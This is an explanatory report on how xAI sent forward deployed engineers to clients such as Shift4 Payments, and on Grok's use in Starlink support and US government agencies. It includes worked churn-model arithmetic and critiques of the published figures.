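# How xAI sends engineers to corporate clients to win business from OpenAI and Anthropic

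## What Bloomberg reported in March 2026, and what engineers do at a client's office

xAI is the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. Its main product is Grok, a family of AI models and the chatbot built on them. Since February 2026 it has belonged to SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company. xAI sells to individuals and to organisations, and by late 2025 it was sending its own engineers to work inside companies that it hoped to sign as customers. The software industry's name for this practice is forward deployed engineering. A forward deployed engineer is on the supplier's payroll but works within a client's organisation, building and installing the supplier's product there.

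Most of the customers xAI wants already buy from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both companies earn much of their revenue by selling businesses access to their models, as The Information has noted. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and later fell out with it. He started xAI to counter what he regards as political bias in such companies' chatbots, especially ChatGPT, according to Rumage's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*.

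### The report of 20 March 2026

Bloomberg's *xAI Sends Engineers to Client Sites to Win Business from OpenAI* (2026) made the office visits widely known. Its main example was Shift4 Payments, whose founder, Jared Isaacman, is an ally of Musk and the head of NASA. Shift4 planned to phase out ChatGPT in favour of Grok.

Taylor Lauber, Shift4's chief executive, told Bloomberg in an interview that the company would make the switch after xAI's on-site work but would keep using Claude for coding. He also said xAI stood out because of the "social signals" it could gather from X, Musk's social network, a remark quoted in Techzine's summary of the article.

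The rest is Bloomberg's own reporting. It said the visits were an attempt to take customers from OpenAI and Anthropic, helped xAI land Shift4, and resembled a wider shift among AI companies. Techzine also credits Bloomberg with the revenue figures, about $500 million expected for 2025 and $2 billion for 2026. Techzine says the Shift4 contract is worth several million dollars but gives no source for that figure.

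Lauber was well placed to know what Shift4 intended, but a plan to phase out a product doesn't show that the company completed the switch. Lauber could also speak for only one customer, and one sale shows that a visit can work, not how often visits do. Working out the success rate would require counting the visits that failed, which suppliers seldom publicise.

### xAI's owners, names and condition

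xAI had changed hands seven weeks earlier. It had itself bought X on 28 March 2025, according to the dates from SpaceX's stock-market prospectus in *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026). SpaceX then bought xAI on 2 February 2026, paying in shares, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion.

This report calls the business xAI, its name in March 2026, although it has since been renamed twice. Musk said in May that xAI would stop being a separate company within SpaceX, SpaceX listed its shares in June, and on 6 July the AI business became SpaceXAI, as reported in Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). On 29 September President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Five days later Musk said that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, according to Constantin's *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed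 SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order* (2026). By 22 October the company was using the long form of that name in SpaceXSI's *Introducing the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network* (2026).

In March 2026 xAI carried billions of dollars in debt and brought in little revenue, much of it from Musk's other businesses, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026). Regulators were looking into the company after Grok spread sexualised images. In February Musk had reorganised the staff into four areas, none of which was selling to businesses, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). The four were the Grok chatbot and its voice product, coding, video generation, and Macrohard, a project to build software agents that could do any office worker's job.

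By 16 March, nine of the eleven co-founders Musk had recruited had also left, along with about a dozen senior engineers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*, 2026). Macrohard was reportedly on pause after its leader left. On 12 March, the day another co-founder announced his exit, Musk wrote on X that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was being rebuilt "from the foundations up" (Bloomberg, *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs*, 2026). The last two co-founders had reportedly left by 28 March (The Next Web, *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company*, 2026).

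xAI was asking companies to rely on Grok in the same weeks that its owner was telling the public the company needed rebuilding. For a client, the departures mattered less in the first few months of a project than in the years after. Many of the people who left had led research. An engineer can connect an existing model to a client's records without their help, but the client also needs researchers to make the next model good.

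### Seats, APIs and the limits of a chatbot

Companies pay for AI in two main ways. The simpler is by seat, meaning a fee for each employee who has access to a product. At an assumed price of $30 a month per seat, a thousand seats cost $360,000 a year, however much employees use the product. TechInformed reported that xAI introduced its workplace versions of Grok, called Grok Business and Grok Enterprise, on 30 December 2025 and promised not to train its models on customers' data.

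The other way is through an API, which lets the client's own software send text to a model and get text back. The supplier usually charges by the token, a fragment of a word. If a company has a model sort 20,000 customer messages a day, at 500 tokens each, it uses 10 million tokens a day. At an assumed $3 per million, that costs $30 a day, or about $11,000 a year, which is very little revenue for the supplier. API revenue becomes large when a client runs many processes through the model or gives it long jobs that take many calls, and somebody has to write the software to do that.

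Buying chatbot seats alone often changes little in how a business runs. For example, an airline employee who asks a chatbot why flights leave late will get a sensible but general answer about weather, crews and congestion, because the chatbot has no access to the airline's rosters or maintenance logs. Pasting in a spreadsheet will get a better answer and may save the employee an hour, but the airline will still schedule its crews as before. To change that, someone has to connect the model to the right records, decide what it may read and alter, and fit its output into the work of the people who draw up the rosters. *Forward Deployed Engineers and the Future of AI Engineering*, a letter from the training company DeepLearning.AI, describes the engineer's task as building and tuning automated workflows to suit one client's needs.

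### Palantir's "Deltas"

The job title comes from Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to armed forces, intelligence agencies and large corporations. The title sounds military, and early employees did often work at forward operating bases and on ships, according to *What is a Forward Deployed Engineer, Anyway?* Engineers in the job have also worked in disaster zones after hurricanes and in shipyard dry docks.

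Hollands (2026) dates the job title to 2011 in *Forward-deployed Job Titles*, a post for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to Hollands, Palantir gave a grander name to its solutions and integration engineers, who rank low in most software companies, and nicknamed them "Deltas" after the US Army's Delta Force. Palantir still uses the nickname, advertising the job in London under the team name Delta.

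People who know the job disagree about how much of it was new. In *Who are Palantir FDEs?*, a thread on Palantir's own forum, one contributor calls it, among other things, "a branded version of solution engineering". An engineer with 14 years in the role rejects that view in the same thread, saying that Palantir has built its platforms by working deeply with customers since the first days of Gotham, its early product for intelligence agencies. Both may be right, because engineers can do an old job under a new title and still be the ones who find out what the product lacks.

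If the veteran is right, a supplier gains knowledge from a visit as well as a fee, and xAI had particular use for that knowledge because it was rebuilding its product. A person briefed on xAI's strategy told The Information that the company was interested in a Palantir-like business, in which engineers work closely with customers on specialised software. The person also said xAI was recruiting senior executives who had overseen and built AI applications for sale to companies.

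### An engagement, step by step

The engineers first choose a problem to work on. Palantir's *Forward Deployed Software Engineer* tells applicants that projects often start from an open question such as "Why are we delaying so many flights?" Georgia Southern University's *What Is a Forward Deployed Engineer?* (2026) cites an engineer at the software company Rippling, formerly of Palantir, who describes the job as three in one: a consultant who draws out the real problem, a product manager who decides what is worth building, and a programmer who builds it. It adds that some organisations split the three roles among two or three people. An engineer might narrow the airline's question about delays to something that can be built, such as a tool that predicts each evening which of the next day's departures will lack a rested crew. At Shift4, the xAI team looked at the health of the customer base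 and at why customers were leaving.

Next the engineers need data, and getting it can take longer than the programming. The records may be in several systems that different departments control. The client's security and legal staff have to agree on what an outsider may see, whether names must be removed first, and whether any text may leave the company's computers. Working on site helps because the engineer can ask the person who runs the database what a badly labelled column means.

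The engineers then build a prototype. In a simple case, it is a short program that collects the records on one flight or customer, sends them to the model with written instructions, and stores the answer where staff can see it. The engineers test it on real cases, look at the wrong answers, and change the instructions or add missing data. In May, SpaceXAI advertised a job, *X Developer Platform* (2026), that involves learning large customers' needs and rapidly building prototypes and integrations for them. The job is about selling X's data, not Grok, but the method is the same.

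A prototype that impresses people in a meeting may still be wrong too often to use, so the client has to measure its error rate. One way is for the engineers to give the program last year's records up to June, have it predict which customers will leave by December, and compare its predictions with who left. Another is to run it alongside the staff without letting it act on its own. xAI, now writing as SpaceXSI (2026), describes doing this in its own customer support department. It connected Grok Bot, its automated assistant, to the systems that hold customers' requests and known faults. The assistant handled each request as if it were in charge, but it could write only internal notes, and a person had to approve every change. As results improved, the team added records of each run to find where the assistant had gone wrong.

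By xAI's own figures, the department handled a 175% rise in requests without hiring, at a cost as low as 20 to 30 cents per resolved request. xAI adds that it might otherwise have hired 200 people, but that number is a guess, and none of the three figures measures whether customers got good answers. xAI was also its own client, so nobody had to persuade a wary legal department. The more useful part of the account is the order of the steps, which was to read first, then propose, then act.

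If the measurements satisfy the client, the two sides sign a contract for seats, API use or both. Techzine reports that the work at Shift4 began in late 2025 and led to the contract. Other suppliers charge for the trial, or sign first and build afterwards. By the time a client signs with xAI, it has a working tool and staff who know it, so it is less likely to start again with another supplier. Switching may be easier than it looks, though, because a program that calls Grok through an API can often call another company's model after modest changes and a new round of testing.

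In the final stage, the handover, the client's staff take over the code, the instructions to the model and the tests. They need the tests most, because a new version of the model can behave differently on the same records. The supplier's engineers then move to another client or stay on, in which case either the client or the supplier pays for their time. They also bring what they have learned back to the supplier. In its advertisement, xAI asks its engineers to gather customers' feedback, press for changes to the product, and turn solved problems into public guides.

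### Neither consultants nor sales support

Like a management consultant, the engineer sits with a client's staff and tries to pin down a vague problem. But the consultant mainly sells advice, while the engineer leaves behind software that the client uses every day. *What is a Forward Deployed Engineer, Anyway?* makes this distinction under the heading "Builders, not Consultants". IT consultants write software too, but an independent one can recommend any supplier's model, whereas an engineer from xAI has come to install Grok, even for a task that Claude might do better. The client has to compare the models itself, as Shift4 did when it kept Claude for coding.

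A sales engineer demonstrates a finished product, answers the buyer's technical questions, perhaps sets up a trial, and moves on once the buyer signs. A forward deployed engineer builds something the supplier did not already have and stays until it works in the client's business. xAI's visits combined parts of both roles. The engineers went to prospective customers to make a sale, but at Shift4 they made it by working on a problem the company already had.

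## Shift4 Payments replaces ChatGPT with Grok and keeps Claude for coding

Shift4 Payments handles card payments for restaurants, hotels, stadiums and shops. It supplies the card terminal, the till software and the link to the card networks, and keeps a small share of each payment. In 2025 it processed $209 billion of payments and had gross revenue of $4.18 billion, or $1.98 billion after the card networks' fees. Christopher Cruz, its finance chief, gave these figures on Shift4's *FOUR Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (FOUR is its stock symbol). After the fees, Shift4 earned an average of 61 cents on every $100 its merchants took.

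In July 2025 Shift4 bought Global Blue, a Swiss firm that arranges tax refunds for tourists who shop abroad, and it has since been selling card terminals to Global Blue's smaller shops. Taylor Lauber, the chief executive, said on the same call that Shift4 could add several thousand small merchants a month outside the Americas. He said small businesses pay the highest rates and often choose a supplier the same day. Merchants that sign up in a day may leave almost as fast, and no sales team can track how satisfied so many shops are, so Shift4 has a practical reason to want software that spots unhappy merchants early.

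### From the first visit to the contract

Techzine's *xAI sends engineers to companies in competition with OpenAI* dates the start of the partnership to late 2025. A Shift4 spokesperson declined to tell Payments Dive, a trade publication, when it had started.

Lauber announced the partnership to investors on 26 February 2026, three weeks before Bloomberg's article, and said that Shift4 would adopt Grok "in virtually every area of our business". In March he told Bloomberg that Shift4 would replace ChatGPT with Grok but keep Claude for coding, where Grok was then behind. Coding is a large exception for a payments company, since Shift4 recorded $99 million of software development costs as an investment in 2025, according to its *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*.

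Techzine reports that the xAI contract is worth several million dollars, which is small compared with such sums. At $5 million a year, it would equal about 0.1% of Shift4's gross revenue and less than 1% of the $682 million the company spent on general and administrative costs in 2025. Outsiders might not notice if a supplier lost a contract of that size.

xAI's engineers also had company. Lauber wrote in the February letter that forward deployed engineers "from several leading AI companies" were working beside Shift4's staff on customer service and on signing up new merchants. He didn't name the companies. If they included OpenAI or Anthropic, Shift4 could compare the rival teams at work, and its choice of Grok counts for more than it would if only xAI had turned up. But the visit alone then can't explain why xAI won, because its competitors were visiting too. It also becomes harder to credit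 xAI with the benefits that Lauber described in the letter, chiefly faster launches in new countries.

### How a model predicts which merchants will leave

On the February call, Lauber said Shift4 was building models that "analyze merchant signals to prevent churn before it happens". Churn is the loss of existing customers. Payments Dive quoted him as saying "personal signals" and reported that Shift4 would use xAI's services to reduce cart abandonment, when online shoppers leave without paying. Carts don't come up in the call transcript. "Merchant" is more likely to be correct, since Shift4's customers are merchants and the xAI team had been studying why customers left. A model built on "personal" signals might be profiling shoppers, which would raise privacy concerns.

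To build a churn model, engineers pick a date in the past and collect what the company knew about each merchant on that day. They mark the merchants that left in the following three months. A program then calculates how much weight to give each warning sign.

Here is a small example with invented numbers. Suppose the model uses three warning signs:

- V is the fall in a merchant's card volume, in percentage points, compared with similar merchants nearby.
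- C is the number of complaints that Shift4 has yet to resolve.
- P is the number of public posts in the past month that complain about paying there.

The model adds them up with their weights and converts the total into a probability:

z = −4 + 0.05V + 0.6C + 0.5P

risk of leaving = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The second formula turns any total into a risk between 0 and 1. A merchant with no warning signs has a total of −4, which gives a risk of about 2%. At 61 cents per $100 of card payments, a restaurant that handles $1 million a year is worth $6,100 a year to Shift4, a hotel that handles $10 million is worth $61,000, and a shop that handles $500,000 is worth $3,050.

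| Merchant | V | C | P | Risk of leaving | Yearly revenue at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | 40 | 1 | 0 | 20% | $1,200 |
| Hotel | 10 | 3 | 2 | 33% | $20,200 |
| Shop | 60 | 0 | 0 | 27% | $820 |

The last column is the risk multiplied by the merchant's yearly value. Suppose a phone call costs $200 in staff time and discounts, and persuades one in five of the merchants that would otherwise leave to stay. Calling the hotel saves about $4,000 on average, calling the restaurant $240, and calling the shop $160. Shift4 should call the hotel first and the restaurant second. It should not call the shop, even though the shop is more likely to leave than the restaurant, because the call would cost more than it saves.

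An ordinary statistics program can do the arithmetic without Grok. A language model, whether Grok, Claude or ChatGPT, can help with the complaints, which arrive as emails, chats and phone calls. It can recognize that three messages from one hotel concern the same broken terminal, or that a polite note asking about the end of a contract is a worse sign than an angry one about a late delivery.

Falling volume can also mislead the model. Several stadiums that use Shift4 closed for a couple of months before the 2026 World Cup so that organisers could prepare them, Lauber said on the company's second-quarter call in August (Shift4 (2026)). A model that used only card volume would have marked those stadiums as about to leave. Comparing each merchant with its neighbours removes the effect of bad weather or a weak month for restaurants, but somebody still has to add stadium closures to the model's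 data.

The phone calls may not work even if the model is accurate. Shift4 could test them by taking 1,000 merchants that the model has flagged, calling 500 at random and leaving the rest alone. If 100 of the called merchants then left, compared with 125 of the others, the calls would have saved 25 merchants, or a fifth of those that would otherwise have left. Without the uncalled group, Shift4 might credit the model with keeping merchants that were never going to leave.

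### Reading the customers' mood every day

Techzine reports that Shift4 uses Grok daily for customer sentiment analysis, which means identifying whether customers are pleased or annoyed, and about what. A typical system gathers the day's support chats, emails, call transcripts and public posts. It sends each one to the language model and asks for the mood, the subject and the merchant's name. A simpler program then counts the answers and compares the totals with those from the past few weeks.

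Suppose 500 messages arrive on a normal day and 60 of them are negative. Chance alone will typically move that number up or down by about seven. If 90 negative messages arrive one day, something has probably gone wrong, and if 50 of them mention card readers freezing after an update, the engineers know to check that update. They can withdraw it before most of the affected merchants call. The same labels can also supply the complaint count for the churn model in the example above.

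The labels are sometimes wrong. A program that counted happy and unhappy words might label "Great, the card reader is down again" as a compliment because of the word "great". Language models handle such sarcasm better but still make mistakes, so staff need to read a sample each week and correct the labels. Shift4 also needs to separate diners' complaints about a restaurant, such as bad soup, from restaurant owners' complaints about Shift4, such as a frozen terminal.

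### What posts on X could add

A language model alone would not have set xAI apart, and Lauber's stated reason for the choice was the "social signals" from X. In the invented example, the hotel's two public posts raised its risk of leaving from 15% to 33%. Without them, calling the hotel would still have saved about $1,900 on average, so Shift4 would have called anyway. For the shop, however, a single post about its broken card reader would have raised the average saving from $160 to $230, just above the cost of the call. Public posts are most useful where Shift4 has few other warning signs, which is usually the case with small merchants, but people seldom write about small merchants.

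Posts on X could alert Shift4 early to a payment fault at a restaurant. On a Saturday night, diners may post that a place is taking only cash an hour before the owner finds time to call support. Posts can also mention a new restaurant, which is a sales lead, or a closure, which explains a drop in payment volume. But an owner who is thinking of changing payment companies is more likely to ask a friend or a rival's salesperson than to post about it. Most diners' opinions of restaurants are on review sites such as Google Maps and Yelp, and they are mainly about food and service, which Shift4 can do little about.

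Hotels attract more comment, especially big chains, though a guest may tag the chain without saying which of its hotels was at fault. For its business with tourists, Shift4 already has a better source than posts about cancelled flights. MarketBeat's *Shift4 Payments Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) records Cruz's explanation in May of how the company estimated the damage the Middle East conflict had done to tax-free shopping. Shift4 compared airlines' seat capacity on the affected routes with shoppers' spending over a long period, found a close fit, and used it to forecast a loss of about $20 million in the second quarter. In August Cruz said the actual loss was slightly smaller than forecast.

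Shift4 has published no similar test for data from X, though one wouldn't be hard to do. The engineers could run the churn model on last year's merchants with and without the posts, and compare how many departures it correctly predicted.

How useful X posts are for learning about shops depends on the country. X is popular in Japan, one of the markets where Lauber wants to expand, so posts there might show which stores tourists complain about. China blocks X, and Chinese tourists mostly write about their shopping on Chinese apps. A boutique in Lisbon or Vienna may go a year without anyone posting about its card terminal.

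Shift4's own marketing also makes it harder to gauge merchants' opinions from posts on X. In its letters to shareholders, the company suggests searching for "Shift4" on X to see "dozens of installs every day". These posts are advertisements for Shift4, and a program that counted them as opinions would overestimate how satisfied merchants are.

X's data sets xAI apart from its rivals, and Lauber may have seen it work in a trial. But X also sells data to outside developers, so a company can buy it without choosing Grok, within the limits X sets on its use. Shift4's own records are probably a better source for finding unhappy merchants, because they cover every merchant and payment.

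### Isaacman, SpaceX and Palantir

Shift4 was a friendlier prospect for xAI than most companies. Its founder, Jared Isaacman, commanded private flights to orbit on SpaceX craft in 2021 and 2024. In 2021 Shift4 also agreed to process payments for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and bought shares in SpaceX. It took in $126 million from selling securities in 2024, according to the accounts in the February letter, which do not name the securities. If Shift4 still held any SpaceX shares in February 2026, it became a part-owner of its new AI supplier when SpaceX bought xAI.

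Isaacman no longer ran Shift4 when xAI's engineers arrived, but he still controlled it through special classes of shares. He exchanged these for ordinary shares early in 2026. Lauber told investors in February that this left Isaacman with about 27% of the ordinary shares and the same voting rights per share as everyone else. Shift4 therefore stopped being a "controlled company", the New York Stock Exchange's term for one in which a single holder has more than half the votes.

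None of this shows that Isaacman chose Grok. Lauber gave commercial reasons for the decision, and Shift4 kept Claude where Claude was better, which a company doing Musk a favour might not have done. Isaacman would also lose money on his own shares if bad software drove merchants away. But a contract worth about 0.1% of revenue would have been a cheap favour, and it gave xAI a customer it could show to others. The ties may have mattered most at the beginning, when xAI needed somebody at Shift4 to let its engineers in. A company with no links to Musk might have turned them away.

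Lauber reminded investors in February that Palantir had been powering Shift4's "mission control platform" for several years, so the news about AI should not surprise them. If that platform already combined merchants' records, it would have saved xAI's engineers some of the slowest work in such a project. Shift4's staff would also have been used to working with an outside supplier's software on important data.

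### What Shift4 reported afterwards

The February transcript quotes Lauber as saying that Shift4 had seen "a doubling in our Grok production" because its technology teams were using AI tools more widely. He probably said "code production", since "Grok production" makes little sense. In that case the gain was in programming, the one job for which Shift4 was keeping Claude, and is not evidence for Grok.

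By May, Shift4 was describing its suppliers more broadly, writing in its *Q1 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) that it was "Working with all AI frontier model companies to drive efficiency". That wording doesn't suggest that Shift4 had settled on Grok. Taken literally, "all" includes OpenAI, though Shift4 had said in March that it would phase out ChatGPT. Both statements could be true if Shift4 had stopped staff from using ChatGPT but still used an OpenAI model in a product. The line may also be loose wording for investors.

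On the May call, an analyst asked Lauber how Shift4 used AI. According to MarketBeat's transcript, he talked about legal and personnel staff learning to use it, and about borrowing ideas from companies such as Goldman Sachs. He said AI helped Shift4 set up customer support, marketing and sales faster in new countries. He also said, "we by no means think we've got the roadmap figured out". He did not name an AI supplier or give a figure for churn in his answer.

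The new countries are the closest thing to a result that outsiders can check. Techzine quotes Lauber as telling Bloomberg in March that Shift4 was "going live in 15 countries in the next three months" and could not expand without the AI tools. *马斯克旗下xAI加码企业服务赛道,贴身策略争夺AI商业客户*, from the Chinese news site 环球网, also gives three months, so the figure probably comes from Bloomberg's article rather than a Techzine error. But in February Lauber had told investors the target was 15 countries during 2026. The May letter repeats that goal for Shift4 One, a handheld device that takes payments, converts currencies and handles tax refunds.

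Shift4 One was live in seven countries in May and twelve in August. If Lauber was referring to this device in March, Shift4 missed the three-month date but was still on schedule for the date it had given investors. He may have misspoken or meant a different launch.

It is also hard to say how much the expansion depended on AI, let alone on Grok. Lauber said in February that experienced Shift4 staff go to each country, work from Global Blue's local office, build a sales force and hand over to a regional manager once they have signed about 100 merchants. By May the company had more than 700 people in sales. AI tools can save time by translating manuals and answering merchants' questions in Czech or Portuguese, but Shift4 still needed people to visit shops.

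On the August call, neither Lauber nor Cruz mentioned xAI, Grok or ChatGPT. Lauber mentioned AI once, when he said that Shift4 had added "propensity models" to its tax-free shopping service so that it could process more refunds. Such models, like churn models, estimate how likely a person is to do something. Lauber didn't say who had built Shift4's. No one on the call said whether staff had stopped using ChatGPT or whether fewer merchants were leaving.

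Shift4's revenue can't show whether Grok helped it keep merchants. FinancialContent's *Shift4 (NYSE:FOUR) misses Q3 2026 sales expectations, stock drops 10.5%* (2026) reported in November that revenue rose 12.1% in the third quarter, to $1.32 billion, slightly less than analysts had expected, and that the shares fell 10.5% on the news. Acquisitions, travel and consumer spending all affect revenue far more than a churn model could in its first year. A better measure would be the share of merchants that left each month before and after Shift4 began using Grok, with a comparison group that got no phone calls. Shift4 gave no such figure in the May letter or on the August call.

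## xAI's first customers: Musk's other companies and US government agencies

For much of its first three years, xAI sold mainly to Musk's other companies and to government bodies, according to Techzine's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Shift4 was an unusual customer because it belonged to neither group.

Both groups were easier to reach than an ordinary company. Musk could bring xAI into his own businesses without persuading a sceptical board. SpaceX was already a large federal contractor and got a fifth of its revenue from the US government, according to its prospectus, cited by Semafor. Musk also lobbied for agencies to adopt Grok. His Department of Government Efficiency, a now-defunct cost-cutting body, told officials at the Department of Homeland Security to use Grok before the department had approved it, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's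 AI growth story* (2026).

A contract with a Musk company can show that Grok handles real work, but it is poor evidence that an independent buyer would choose it. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes SpaceX, xAI and X as having been "under common control" even before they merged, so Starlink was never an independent customer. Tesla, which has many shareholders besides Musk, put Grok in its cars but brought xAI only $2 million of revenue in 2025, according to *SpaceX Filing Reveals How Elon Musk’s Companies Pay Each Other* (2026).

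Musk doesn't control government agencies, so their contracts could be better evidence of demand than those with his own companies. But agencies tend to sign with several AI suppliers at once, at prices close to zero. Stronger evidence would be that their staff use Grok and that the agencies keep it after the price goes up.

### How Grok handles a Starlink call

For years Starlink customers reported faults mainly through written tickets. Starlink opened a phone line for the US and Canada in 2024, at first only on weekdays, according to Tesla North's *Starlink Finally Launches 24/7 Live Phone Support* (2026). Grok was answering customers' written questions by September 2025, according to Tesla North's *SpaceX’s Starlink Rolls Out Grok AI Chatbot for Customer Support* (2025). By February 2026 it was taking phone orders from US customers.

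Techzine presents Starlink as an earlier case of the approach xAI took at Shift4. xAI says in *Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0* (2026) that it built its voice model in close collaboration with partners such as Starlink. Starlink's phone agent now handles billing, deliveries, faults and new orders. It can also ship replacement equipment and credit customers' bills. In April it had 28 tools, which are functions in the client's software that the model can trigger, such as looking up an account.

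Suppose a Starlink customer calls support because her dish stopped working after a storm. The line connects her to Grok immediately, without first checking that her phone number belongs to an account, according to Tech Newsday's *SpaceX rolls out Grok AI voice assistant for Starlink customer support*. Grok asks what is wrong, finds her account, runs a diagnostic test and reads the result. If the test points to a loose cable, Grok can talk her through reconnecting it.

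If the dish is dead, Grok looks up which replacements she can have and confirms the address on file. If she has moved, she may give the new address as number 41 and then correct herself to 14. Grok has to keep the correction, send the address to a lookup tool, and read the full version back to her, because a misheard number would be an expensive mistake that sent the dish to the wrong house. Once she agrees, Grok ships the new dish. Starlink also has to verify who is calling before Grok gives away equipment or credit, because anyone can now reach it from any phone.

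A customer can ask Grok for a person. Grok then asks when she is free and what time zone she is in, and books a call from a human agent. Tech Newsday reports that in testing a person followed up within minutes of a complaint. The handover works better if that person already knows what the customer has tried. Salesforce sells Vivint, a home-security company, a support agent that writes a briefing for the employee who takes over, using the conversation and data from the customer's devices. xAI described no such briefing in its August account of the phone line, *How Starlink handles 20,000 calls a day on Grok Voice* (2026).

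Written questions are handled similarly, but without the problems of accents and bad phone lines. The chatbot answers only questions about Starlink's services, usually within several seconds, according to Digital Watch's *Starlink adds Grok AI chatbot to improve customer support*.

### The published results

xAI published all the figures below, and its August account contains two sets that disagree.

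| xAI's account | Weekday calls | Handled without a person | Sales enquiries that became orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Not given | 70% | 20% |
| August 2026, headline figures | 15,000 | 60% | Not given |
| August 2026, main text | About 20,000 | About 70% | Mid-20s |

The two August sets of figures may cover different months or count different calls. For a company that gets 100,000 support calls a week, the difference between 60% and 70% is 10,000 calls that staff have to answer, which affects how many people it needs to employ.

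xAI also changed its wording. In April it said that Grok "resolved" 70% of support enquiries, while in August it gave the share as "containment", which usually means that a call ended without going to a person. A customer who hangs up in frustration can count as contained. If 70 callers in 100 never reach a person but 15 of them ring again that week about the same fault, Grok has solved the problem for 55 at most. Starlink could measure this from its own call records.

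The sales figures are easier to check because each order leaves a record. xAI reports about 3,000 orders a week, which at a conversion rate of 24.5% implies about 12,000 sales calls, roughly a tenth of all the calls Grok answers. But people who call a sales line are often already inclined to buy. We can't tell whether Grok sells well or just costs less without knowing how many of the same callers a human salesperson would have signed up.

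In July, xAI ran an A/B test of a new version of the voice model on Starlink's line. Some callers got one version and some another, so that a special offer or a satellite outage would affect both groups alike. xAI reported "a significant increase" in both sales and containment, according to Webull, but the quoted statement has no numbers. In the table, however, the containment rate was 70% in April and no higher in August.

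Even with these doubts, Starlink is a serious demonstration of Grok. Thousands of people call every day about real faults, and xAI says many are older people in rural areas who are used to doing business by phone. Another company could reasonably conclude that Grok can run a busy phone line, but it would still have to find out whether a rival's model could do so better or for less.

### Forty-two cents per agency

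The General Services Administration negotiates purchases for the whole US government. In September 2025 it agreed with xAI that any federal agency could use Grok for 42 cents until March 2027. OpenAI was charging agencies $1 a year for ChatGPT at the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025).

The price covered the models Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast. xAI also promised training and "dedicated engineers" to help agencies fit Grok into their work, according to GSA (2025). Agencies could later upgrade to subscriptions with more features, higher usage limits, and security that matched federal and military standards.

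At 42 cents each, 100 agencies would have paid xAI $42 in total. The engineers were therefore a sales expense, which xAI could recover only if agencies later bought the more expensive subscriptions. Reuters describes near-free pricing as a common tactic for drawing agencies into expensive contracts later. The low price also makes the number of sign-ups almost meaningless as a measure of use, since an agency may pay 42 cents for a product it never uses.

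In September 2026, OpenAI signed a new agreement with GSA that runs through 2028 and charges by consumption, Will (2026) reports in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. xAI's offer still runs until March, so agencies haven't yet shown whether they would keep Grok at a normal price.

The military deals are larger. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded xAI and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each and also gave contracts to Google and Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). The department can spend far less than the maximum. Because it gave contracts to all four companies, xAI's award doesn't show a preference for Grok.

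In December 2025 the department agreed to put Grok on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff. Grok went live there on 31 August 2026, the same day as a military version of ChatGPT. By then the platform had more than 1.7 million users, according to *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* (Jamison, 2026). They had joined before Grok was available, so the number doesn't measure Grok's popularity. The department suggests using Grok for market research before purchases and for managing supplies.

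### Engineers with security clearances

xAI's advertisements for government engineers describe much the same job as its visits to companies. In xAI's *Member of Technical Staff*, an advertisement that has since closed, the company sought people to work directly with federal and corporate customers. xAI compared the role to that of a "hands-on AI startup CTO", meaning the chief technical officer of a small company. It offered $180,000 to $440,000 a year plus shares, and asked for at least six years' experience.

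SpaceX took over this recruitment after it bought xAI. Its *AI Engineer, Special Programs* (2026) lists many of the same duties but covers only federal work, in a department named Starshield AI Engineering. Starshield is SpaceX's brand for government and military services, and the Defense Department also used it when launching Grok. The pay is lower, at $135,000 to $230,000 before shares and bonuses. Applicants need only one year's experience but must already hold a Top Secret clearance, which xAI had only preferred.

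SpaceX tells applicants that they may spend 20% of their time, or about one day a week, travelling to government sites. IT-Online reports that a related SpaceX job involves preparing AI software for classified networks that are "air-gapped", or cut off from outside connections. A visit to Shift4 helped xAI make a sale, but an air-gapped network needs someone on site for the product to work at all, because a supplier can't log in from its own office to fix a fault.

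### How much agencies use Grok

Reuters found more than 400 entries that named a supplier in the government's list of AI uses for 2025. Only three involved xAI or Grok, compared with 234 for tools based on OpenAI's models, 33 for Google's and 26 for Claude. The three were small trials at the Election Assistance Commission and at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an Energy Department research centre. Reuters also found some everyday uses, such as drafting documents and posting on social media.

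The count has flaws. Agencies often left the supplier's name blank, and they disagreed about what counted as a use. The list leaves out the Pentagon, and the OpenAI total includes Microsoft Copilot, which runs on OpenAI's models. Grok's 42-cent offer began in late September 2025, so agencies had three months to adopt it before the year ended. Even so, a deal that came with free engineers and the support of Musk's government office had produced very little by the end of the year.

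In April 2026 xAI lost a bid to build a product for the Department of Veterans Affairs because Grok had not met the requirements, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. The Department of Agriculture was sponsoring xAI's application for the security approval that sensitive civilian work requires, but three of the department's technology staff said they didn't know of anyone there using Grok. A Pentagon source said that many staff preferred other companies' tools. These accounts come from a handful of mostly anonymous people, but they are consistent with the count. An engineer placed with a client also can't remove some of the obstacles, such as a missing security approval.

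### The Office of Personnel Management drops Claude

On 4 March 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handles staffing policy for the federal government, removed Claude from its public list of AI tools and added Grok and Codex, OpenAI's tool for programmers. At first glance, xAI appears to have won the agency from Anthropic.

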